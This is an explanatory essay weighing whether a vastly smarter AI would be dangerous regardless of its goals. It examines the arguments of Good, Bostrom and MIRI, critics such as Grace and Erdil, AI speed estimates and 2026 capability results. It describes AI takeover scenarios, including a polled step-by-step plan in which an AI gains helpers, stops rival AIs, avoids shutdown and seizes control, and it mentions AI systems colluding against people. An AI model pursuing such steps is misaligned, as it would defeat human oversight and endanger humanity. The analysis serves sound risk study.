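# Would a vastly smarter AI be dangerous whatever its goals? The argument, and the comparison with corporations, states and markets

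## The thought experiment and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Writers on the dangers of AI often introduce the idea through a thought experiment in which a machine thinks far faster and better than any person and has goals that conflict with people's. They then ask who would get their way, and usually answer that the machine would, more or less whatever its goals were. Prominent computer scientists disagree about whether this is convincing, and much of their disagreement is about how such a machine would differ from the companies, governments and markets that already outperform any individual.

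*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a typical version of the thought experiment. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *The Problem* asks the reader to imagine a small country inhabited only by brilliant scientists who never stop working and who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. One week in the outside world gives them almost two hundred years of thinking time. MIRI expects this country to win a conflict with everyone else because it would have better technology, as a modern army would against a medieval one. It considers this scenario a minimum, since computers may run even faster and may also think better thoughts. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow the scientists down, but expects the delay to be too small to save the rest of the world.

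Two comparisons often accompany the story. The first is with Stockfish, a leading chess program, which everybody knows will beat a human champion even though nobody can say which moves it will play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, use this comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), it explains why they feel able to predict humanity's defeat without predicting how it would happen. The second is with gorillas, whose survival now depends largely on humans. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, draws the parallel that human survival would likewise depend on the machine.

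But the rules of chess make Stockfish's goal the opposite of its opponent's. The game therefore illustrates how a much stronger player beats a weaker one, but gives no reason to expect that a machine with an arbitrary goal would be in conflict with people. The gorilla comparison is relevant to that question, because gorillas have suffered even though most people have nothing against them.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

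The worry is as old as the field. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell quotes Alan Turing's remark that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" The first full statement of the worry came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War.

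Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He was comparing the machine with a single person, whereas in MIRI's story it outdoes the whole of humanity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

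People often quote that conclusion but tend to leave off the end of the sentence. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good added a proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers also tend to omit the opening of Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was writing during the Cold War and thought people needed its help.

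Good, who founded the argument, did not believe that a vastly smarter machine would be dangerous whatever its goals. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He became pessimistic in old age. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He did not claim in the note that nearly every goal a machine could have is deadly.

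Bostrom came closer to making that claim in 2014. John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reduces his case to three theses. The first mover thesis holds that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences and form a "singleton", a single power able to shape the future of all Earth-originating intelligent life. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Together, they describe a machine that could take control, might have almost any goal, and would have reason to take control whatever that goal was.

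Other readers divide the book's argument differently but find much the same structure. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes a "superpower" premise that the machine could take control of every resource on Earth, including people. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, written by a sceptic, the machine goes on to capture most of the resources of the accessible universe and use them in ways that conflict with human values. Each version has a step about power and a separate step about aims. In Betz's rendering, Bostrom concludes only that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

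Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine to kill everyone, and MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above ninety percent if governments do not intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the machine to be malicious. According to a summary by AI Frontiers, they compare it to people who clear the forests where orangutans live, who would prefer the orangutans to thrive but want the land. Their thesis has a condition that the book's title omits. It applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. They think current techniques give developers very little control over which goals a system ends up with. A person could accept that and still hold that some other method would produce a perfectly safe superintelligence.

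### The argument in three premises

Without the scientists, the chessboard and the gorillas, the thought experiment comes down to this:

1. Superiority premise: an AI could exist that is vastly smarter and faster than people.
2. Decisiveness premise: a large enough advantage in intelligence would let the AI prevail over people, whatever resources they start with.
3. Any-goal premise: for nearly any goal the AI might have, using that advantage would be disastrous for people.

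Conclusion: if anyone builds such an AI, then almost whatever its goals, the result will be disastrous for people.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the superiority premise is false, there is nothing to discuss. If the decisiveness premise is false, a hostile superintelligence would be a dangerous opponent, but people might still contain it, as they have contained others. If the any-goal premise is false, the machine could still be all-powerful, but the outcome would depend on which goal its makers had given it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise treats the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals and the AI's chances of overthrowing humanity as separate open questions.

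MIRI similarly divides the danger into a claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to wipe out humanity and a claim that it would be able to. Misaligned here means having goals that conflict with those of the people affected. Because the definition already includes conflict, the claim that misaligned machines are dangerous is much weaker than the claim that nearly all machines would be. Only the stronger claim supports the thought experiment's conclusion that a vastly smarter AI would be dangerous whatever its goals.

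All three premises assume that the AI has goals in the relevant sense. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and finds new routes when the old ones are blocked. It doesn't need feelings or desires, so the chess program Stockfish counts. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, set out the standard argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) to look for holes in it. The first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed in this sense. The second is that the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The third is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they would be able to take control of it.

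Grace's outline is a forecast about systems people are likely to build, while the thought experiment is a claim about what would follow if someone built one. Supporting the forecast requires showing that developers will fail to give their systems acceptable goals. Grace lists reasons for thinking so, including that nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful AI any specific goal. The thought experiment appears not to need this evidence, because if nearly every goal is disastrous, it seems not to matter what developers are trying to do.

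Even if nearly every possible goal is dangerous, it matters how an AI system gets its goals, because some goals are safe. Suppose only one in a billion possible goals is safe for people. Developers would be looking for the safe one rather than choosing at random, so we can't infer much about their chances of finding it from the proportion of bad goals. MIRI compares the situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose. The comparison is fair only if MIRI is also right that training cannot reliably steer a system towards a chosen goal. So the any-goal premise yields a prediction only when combined with some view about how AI systems get their goals.

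### What "regardless of its goals" can mean

People who call a superintelligence dangerous regardless of its goals may be making any of several claims. One is that the AI would achieve its goal, whatever the goal was. Another is that pursuing nearly any goal would lead it to harm people. A third is that the harm would be permanent. It is easy to move from one claim to the next in conversation, but the later claims don't follow from the earlier ones.

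Suppose an AI is certain to achieve its goal, and that goal is the one Good recommended, serving human beings. Suppose too that its designers expressed the goal correctly, which may be very hard but is not contradictory. The AI will then serve people well and cause no harm, even though it would have succeeded at any other goal. This one example is enough to show that guaranteed success does not imply harm.

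Yudkowsky (2015), who is not a sceptic, relies on this point in *The Value Loading Problem*. He writes that if an extremely powerful mind is around, "what it wants is probably what will happen", and he concludes that designers must get its wants right. He contrasts a cosmos full of strange and mostly happy intelligences with one in which a machine has turned most of the available matter into paperclips, and the same amount of power could produce either. On this reading, "regardless of its goals" describes a machine whose goals determine what happens, which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase suggests.

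The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, also doesn't show that success would lead to harm. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself how to be good. But the thesis allows a benevolent superintelligence just as readily as a murderous one. To get from success to harm, the argument needs instrumental convergence, or some other premise that gives machines with harmless-sounding goals a reason to take what people need.

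An AI could do harm without succeeding, since a failed attempt to seize control of a country could cause a great many deaths. The harm also need not be permanent. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* observes that powerful countries have dominated weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. For the harm to be permanent, the AI would have to keep winning against people who had learned from their first defeat, and perhaps against other AIs as well. People who accept the decisiveness premise see no difficulty there, since an AI in full control could simply prevent a recovery. But they are then relying on that premise a second time, and in a stronger form, because the AI must keep control as well as gain it.

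### A poll about the takeover

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used a sequence of Twitter polls to find out at which point people stop believing an AI takeover story. He asked respondents to assume that a superintelligent agent was loose on the internet, smarter and much faster than people, able to copy itself wherever it had the computing power, and bent on killing everyone. They also had to assume that it could not improve its own intelligence or invent any fundamentally new technology. It had to follow a simple plan that a human could understand, which ran from acquiring money and helpers, through stopping rival AIs and avoiding a shutdown, to taking control. For each step, respondents said whether it would almost certainly work, probably work or probably fail, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

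Mowshowitz thought the AI would obviously win even so, but 49.1% of his respondents thought the AI was not favored to succeed with the plan as a whole, and 34.1% thought it was. The rest had most likely picked the option for people who only wanted to see the results. The step respondents disputed most was stopping other superintelligent AIs from coming into existence, which 48.6% expected to fail and 43.7% expected to work. Mowshowitz considered this the right place to object. If rival AIs exist, they can fight back, and the contest is then between AIs.

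Some of the other answers are hard to interpret as probabilities. About a third of respondents expected humans to survive even at the final step, where the AI already controlled the future, had automated everything it depended on and still wanted them dead. Mowshowitz found that mostly the same people, some 30%, rejected each of the later steps, and he suspected that many of them had never accepted the premise of a machine so much more capable than themselves. He also granted that his sample was unusual and biased. The figures show where people who follow this debate doubted the argument, and for many of them the doubt was about the presence of other AIs. They are not a guide to public opinion, and even less to the odds of a takeover.

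That doubt reveals a gap in the decisiveness premise, which covers only one AI and humanity. Bostrom fills the gap with his first mover thesis, that the first superintelligence would get so far ahead that no second one could challenge it. Anyone who expects several to arrive at about the same time needs a different argument, because an AI that could beat humanity might still be unable to beat its peers. Such a standoff might or might not be good for people.

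The poll has no bearing on the premise that a vastly smarter AI would be dangerous whatever its goals. Mowshowitz stipulated that the AI had a hostile goal, and when a reader objected that the danger did not require one, he replied that he had included it to avoid arguments about motive. A respondent could have given the AI a 99% chance of victory at every step and still thought superintelligence quite safe, because they believed nobody would ever build one that wanted people dead.

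Critics of the thought experiment reply to both premises at once. Corporations, states and markets outperform any individual and do not share human goals, so similar reasoning seems to imply that they would destroy or displace humanity, yet they have not. If the critics are right, the argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning applied to another case leads to a conclusion known to be false. Its defenders then need to explain why these systems are not an existential risk too, as AI Impacts asks in the case of corporations.

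## What "vastly smarter and faster" means

The phrase "vastly smarter and faster than people" could describe several different machines. One might think much as a person does, but at a thousand times the speed. Another might consist of a million ordinary minds working together, and a third might grasp things that no person ever could. Writers also disagree about whether the machine has to outdo the best individual, a large organization or everyone alive. These choices affect how plausible the superiority and decisiveness premises are.

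### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

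Bostrom adds that an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a human brain could watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is a little too high, since a cup dropped from one metre lands in under half a second, which would feel like about 75 minutes. But thinking faster doesn't make the cup land sooner, nor does it speed up anything else the emulation needs from the physical world.

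A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current system across many general domains. Bostrom's example is an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. Companies also combine the work of many people, and can, for example, design every part of a smartphone at once. But according to AISafety.info, a website that answers introductory questions about AI risk, Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

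We don't know how much all those extra minds would achieve. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Phil Goetz reported that, by his count of significant scientific advances in four published lists, advances per scientist fell by a factor of between one thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as much, which would mean that total output had hardly changed. Others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, and doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. On either account, multiplying the population by a million would probably multiply discoveries by less than that.

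A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". AISafety.info gives the example of Einstein, who invented general relativity when ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed. Bostrom also compares people with other animals. Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. The reading-group guide says it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor, which may be why the thought experiment's numbers, such as MIRI's ten thousand, are about speed.

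A machine could be superintelligent in one of these ways and ordinary in another. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes limiting an AI's hardware to keep it manageable, but concedes that a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality. Bostrom thinks the differences might not last, because any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

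### Throughput and latency

Engineers distinguish two measures of speed that people often confuse. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long it takes to complete one job. Adding workers raises throughput, but it reduces latency only if the workers can divide each job among themselves.

Suppose a project takes one person a hundred hours, and ten of those hours are spent on steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Ten thousand people could in principle finish the other ninety hours in about half a minute, but the project would still take them ten hours. A single worker who thought ten thousand times faster would finish the whole project in 36 seconds.

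The reading-group guide gives a more everyday example, looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a bit quicker than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task, since it doesn't have to split up the work or spend time communicating. Groups may have an advantage when their members know different things, although a fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

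MIRI's country of scientists has both advantages, because there are many of them and each thinks ten thousand times faster than normal. Ten thousand ordinary scientists might do as much work in a year as one of these faster scientists, but they could not do it all in sequence or react as quickly.

### Smarter than whom?

Grace uses "superhuman" for systems that are "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set a higher bar, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Both definitions compare the machine with individuals, whereas *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that opposes building superintelligence, compares it with humanity's collective expertise. The essay's bare minimum is a large number of AI systems that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at a hundred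 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. It uses ASI, or artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of twenty thousand, that would mean beating 200,000 person-years of skilled work within one year.

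The definition limits people to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. If they could use any technology, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. Grace makes a related point that an AI that produces art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had AI tools. Genewein and colleagues keep their definition stable by holding the tools fixed, but people in an actual conflict with a superintelligence would have the tools of their own time, which might include other powerful AI systems.

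By Grace's standard, the superiority premise is easy to accept, since few people would insist that the cleverest existing human is as clever as anything could be. The decisiveness premise becomes hard to accept, because a machine slightly better than the best human is still only one mind. Grace observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Expecting a machine somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than such a project is, in Grace's words, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

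A machine that met DeepMind's standard could outdo an entire research field, in weapons design and political strategy as well as in mathematics. It would be much closer to being able to prevail over people, but it is harder to show that anyone could build one. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. They also list possible bottlenecks and treat the size of each as an open question. Even DeepMind's standard is lower than the decisiveness premise needs. Twenty thousand experts are about as many people as work in a large corporation, whereas the machine's opponents would be eight billion people who already own the factories and the armies.

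The argument works only if "vastly smarter and faster" means the same thing in each premise, so that the machine that could exist is also the one that would win. Suppose someone argues that human brains are surely not the best possible, so a machine could probably be somewhat smarter than any of us, and then describes how easily a civilization of geniuses would win a war. Both claims may be true, but the first is about a less capable machine than the second.

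### The advantages of being digital

A good reason to think that machines could clear the higher bar is that software can do things brains cannot. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages:

- An AI can take in and put out information very quickly, and today's language models already read several books in seconds.
- More computing power can speed up its thinking, either by running the steps faster or by running more of them side by side.
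- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorize much of the internet.
- It can move from one computer to another.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.
- Copies can share their experience directly, without having to explain it to one another.

A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait years while someone trains, and the new surgeon starts without the memories of those already working there. An AI's operators could make a thousand copies of their best system as soon as they had the computers to run them. Genewein and colleagues emphasize that all six advantages grow as computers improve. They expect AI to benefit disproportionately from better computers, though people benefit too.

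Most of the list is about speed and numbers. Copying an AI raises throughput, and sharing experience removes some of the communication that slows down human organizations, but neither obviously produces the deeper understanding that Bostrom calls quality. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a system would not make any one of them more intelligent, though they think a large organization of copies could be much more capable than its members. They also mention some disadvantages, including that digital computers may use more energy than analog systems such as brains. N. Lawrence has argued that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little of what they think, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to form them.

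Genewein and colleagues also say that an ASI would be "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful". It could not send signals faster than light or compute without using energy. Some problems would take any computer impossibly long, and others can't be solved by any procedure. It would have incomplete information and would sometimes have to wait for physical experiments. How far performance can rise above the human best also varies from task to task. But these limits don't settle much about particular abilities. Genewein and colleagues say they can't tell from the limits whether an ASI could cure ageing. We also can't tell from them whether it could defeat humanity, which would take far less than omnipotence.

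### Ten thousand times faster

The claim that machines could think thousands of times faster than people usually rests on a comparison between transistors and neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor is ten million times faster. They then suppose that reproducing the effect of a single neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, each depending on the last, which would reduce the speed advantage to ten thousand times.

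Only operations performed in sequence matter here. If imitating a neuron also takes hundreds of transistors working side by side, the machine will need more hardware but no more time. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a thousand steps very generous. They are roughly estimating what existing transistors would permit if somebody knew how to arrange them, and don't present a thousand as the number of steps needed to simulate a neuron in full biological detail. The figure also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, though they would be surprised if it required many more than a thousand steps in sequence.

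Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), objects to inferring an AI's speed of thought from its chip's clock speed. The A100, a chip made for AI, ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. But it needs around 4.5 microseconds to do even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network, and about 100 microseconds to do one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A typical language model might have a hundred layers with at least two of these multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before it. Two hundred multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce about fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) a second in sequence, which is not far from human reading speed. Serving many users at once raises the chip's total output but doesn't get any of them an answer sooner.

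Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans. They did write faster. A commenter on the post estimated that a language model produces about twenty words a second, against one for a person typing quickly. That roughly twentyfold advantage is five hundred times smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied that purpose-built hardware could do far better. If every connection in a network had its own circuit, the network might run about a million times faster than a brain. But built this way, a network the size of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon as a leading chip of the day. A critic calculated that the circuits for a much larger network would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross them would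 limit the clock to some 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer had put the brain's rate at about a thousand, so even by the critic's figure the machine would still be 300 times faster, or less if signals have to cross more than once per tick. The engineer answered that designers would split the network among many chips, but also thought nobody would build one soon, because slower systems that share hardware make more money.

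Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics allows, and Erdil describes how fast AI systems ran in January 2024, so both could be right. In *llms can be faster*, Gwern agrees with the more general point that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and cites specialized chips that already generate text with very low latency. But the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concerns AI built with something like current techniques. Erdil's fifty tokens a second is a better starting point for predicting how such a system would behave than a transistor's switching speed, even if engineers soon improve on that rate. The first systems to reach a given level of ability may also be slow. A participant in the same discussion recalled that in 1997 a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the top players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did.

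### Where the systems of 2026 stand

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

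In the run, ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours each, a total of 880,000 hours, or about what 440 people work in a year. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 a second for each agent if they were all active throughout. So the individual agents seem to have worked at about the pace Erdil described, and the system was fast because there were so many of them. But the number of agents can't fully explain the result, because mathematicians had surely spent far more than 440 working years on these equations. The model must also have been very good at mathematics, or had an excellent starting point.

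According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the AI's Navier–Stokes solution relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had got as far as showing that a fluid can reach infinite speed under a force that isn't smooth. OpenAI's staff also steered the work. When about a hundred agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved more agents onto the problem and passed useful ideas between groups.

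OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the run used several million dollars' worth of computing, Quanta Magazine reports. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling by a factor of at least four each year. If this continued for ten years, the cost would fall by a factor of about a million, and anyone could repeat the run for a few dollars. Cheaper computing lets people run more agents, but it doesn't by itself make them think faster.

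Results on more ordinary work give a different impression. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. A system's score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The top score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic itself reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

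Despite this rapid rise, one of the best public models still did worse than a single professional on most of the projects. OpenAI's unreleased system might score higher. Even so, solving one problem that had defeated a whole research field is far short of outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything, as DeepMind's definition requires. The index couldn't show that a system met that definition, because work far better than the professional's counts the same as work that is equally good. A system that scored 100% would have matched one professional at a time, a level that Genewein and colleagues place somewhere between AGI and ASI.

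## Whether the more intelligent side wins

Nobody can directly test the decisiveness premise, which is that a large enough advantage in intelligence would let an AI prevail over people. Both sides of the debate therefore look for cases where one party is already much smarter than the other. Those who accept the premise usually begin with humans and the other apes.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas and people descend from the same ancestors. People became much more intelligent, and gorillas now depend on human goodwill, although a gorilla is far stronger than a person. The comparison is meant to show that intelligence can outweigh other advantages, and that a species can lose control of its future to a smarter one.

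In his article, Russell uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees from people. Russell is right that one side can be ahead on some dimension of intelligence and still be at the other's mercy.

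The apes are only a single case in support of the decisiveness premise, and the timing fits it poorly. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they were no great threat to gorillas. They became one only recently, when they had guns, farms and logging roads. Gorillas would never have invented any of these, so intelligence was necessary, but for most of human history it wasn't enough.

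### The Stone Age genius

Grace thinks that people owe their power mostly to knowledge that they share and save up over generations. She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice the whole day, while Bob can order furniture, electronics, and drinks from another continent. Bob's power does come from intelligence, but mostly from that of the people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from much better coordination through banks and the internet, while Alice can hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes at best.

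Grace also doubts that Alice would have had a huge advantage if she had been born later and inherited the same knowledge as everyone else, since the geniuses of today live much like other people. By her figures, someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She also notices that people who become very rich or famous through cleverness are often those who display it, such as writers and comedians, and less often scientists and engineers, who use it to make decisions about the world.

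Grace's explanation is that any one person adds almost nothing to the technology they use. Someone twice as smart as everybody else can buy more of the same technology, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good. She says the same of weapons, using von Neumann and the Manhattan Project as her example. She finds it plausible that the project would have needed twice the labour without certain people, but suspects that those people were mostly the ones running it.

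The Manhattan Project may be a misleading guide, because most of its hundred thousand workers built and operated factories, so their number is weak evidence of how much thinking a bomb requires. Grace herself describes a kind of problem where adding people doesn't help. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten. Humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either, so the first machine that can is ahead of the entire species, even if it is only a little better than the best mathematician. How far a slightly superhuman AI could get therefore depends on whether gaining power is more like solving a ten or more like building an industry.

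Grace also points out that elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and don't obviously have more control over their surroundings. *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk published on the website Idle Words, adds sillier examples. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and Einstein might have failed even by force. In the 1930s the Australian army attacked emus with machine guns, but the emus scattered and got away.

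These cases show that the smarter party doesn't automatically get what it wants, but they are weak evidence about what a smarter party could do if it were determined to win. Elephants have nothing to gain from defeating gnats, and Australia sent only three men with two guns against the emus. If Australians had believed that the emus threatened their survival, the outcome would have been very different. Much like Russell's apes, the emus were safe as long as people had other priorities.

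Grace's most careful objection is to the claim that whoever has more intelligence today will tend to have more control tomorrow, even against someone who starts with more of everything else. This is easy to confuse with the claim that whoever has more control today will tend to have still more tomorrow. The decisiveness premise needs the claim about intelligence, and Grace doesn't know of any reason to believe it. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might start with none of them.

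### Are people too alike for the comparison to work?

An obvious reply is that if the cleverest and dullest people are close together on a scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, comparing their salaries can't tell us what a very large gap in intelligence would do. A few IQ points might bring a few thousand dollars more in salary, while a gap like the one between people and gorillas might bring complete control over the other side.

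Grace answers with chess ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Grace puts the best human players about 2,000 points above the worst. Using guesses from an online chess forum, she puts amateurs between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. So the human range seems large compared with the range below it. She adds that programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

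The ratings don't support her as well as she suggests. The human range is five times the gap between random and amateur play if that gap is 400 points, but smaller than the gap if it is 2,800. More importantly, players' ratings differ largely because some have practised far more than others, and cognitive test scores correlate only weakly with chess strength. So the ratings show that people vary enormously in a trained skill, but the reply was about general intelligence.

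Grace could say that power depends on trained skill. But then IQ is the wrong measure, because people who are exceptionally skilled at politics do end up with more power than the rest of us. Her point about the history of computer chess is better because it is about machines. It suggests that AI systems may take a long time to pass through the range of human ability, which would give people time to prepare. But it isn't evidence about what happens once a machine is far above that range.

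### Machines that inherit what people know

Other critics accept Grace's account of human power and apply it to machines. If humans are powerful because they can use each other's discoveries and coordinate with millions of people, an AI that has read much of the internet and works as thousands of identical copies should be even more powerful.

Grace partly concedes this. Her best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at extracting what they need from humanity's stock of information, and at coordinating. She admits that, in that case, her objection may make little difference to the outcome. She has some reservations, because people also learn a lot by copying one another's habits and inherit knowledge in the form of objects. Whoever owns a factory benefits from what its builders knew, even if nobody wrote it down.

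Much of Bob's power also depends on what other people allow him to do. He can own property, vote and take a job, which people may not let an AI do. If an AI does valuable work and its owner keeps the money, the owner gains power rather than the AI.

Still, the concession limits the objection, which counts heavily against a single machine a little cleverer than von Neumann but hardly at all against a huge number of well-coordinated ones. Grace says that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. So she accepts the decisiveness premise for a big enough advantage, but disputes that anyone has shown how big it must be, or that AI systems will reach it before people have had plenty of practice in dealing with them.

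Two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace's essay think she considers the wrong level of capability. Grace asks whether an AI somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower humanity. They expect developers to keep improving AI long after that, because people want things that nobody can achieve today, such as an end to all disease. Competition also drives improvement, since an AI that is good enough to win an election this year won't be good enough once the other party has one too. They argue that the systems will eventually be capable enough to disempower humanity, and that it doesn't much matter if the first superhuman ones are not.

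This is a good answer if Grace was trying to show that AI will never be dangerous, but it is less good as a defence of the decisiveness premise, because the ability needed to overpower humanity will rise as well. A modern infantryman has far more firepower than a medieval one but is no closer to conquering the world, since everyone else's weapons have improved too. Likewise, people facing a very capable AI would have other AI systems to help them.

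Grace thinks such tools might be nearly enough for large, important tasks. Someone who can multiply in their head has an edge over someone with a calculator when buying groceries, but not when buying a house, because fetching the calculator takes little of the total time. The edge would remain when there is no time to consult a tool. Her reasoning also assumes that the tools will serve the people using them. The two researchers think AI systems may well collude with one another, and people would then lose the help just when they needed it.

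### Headroom

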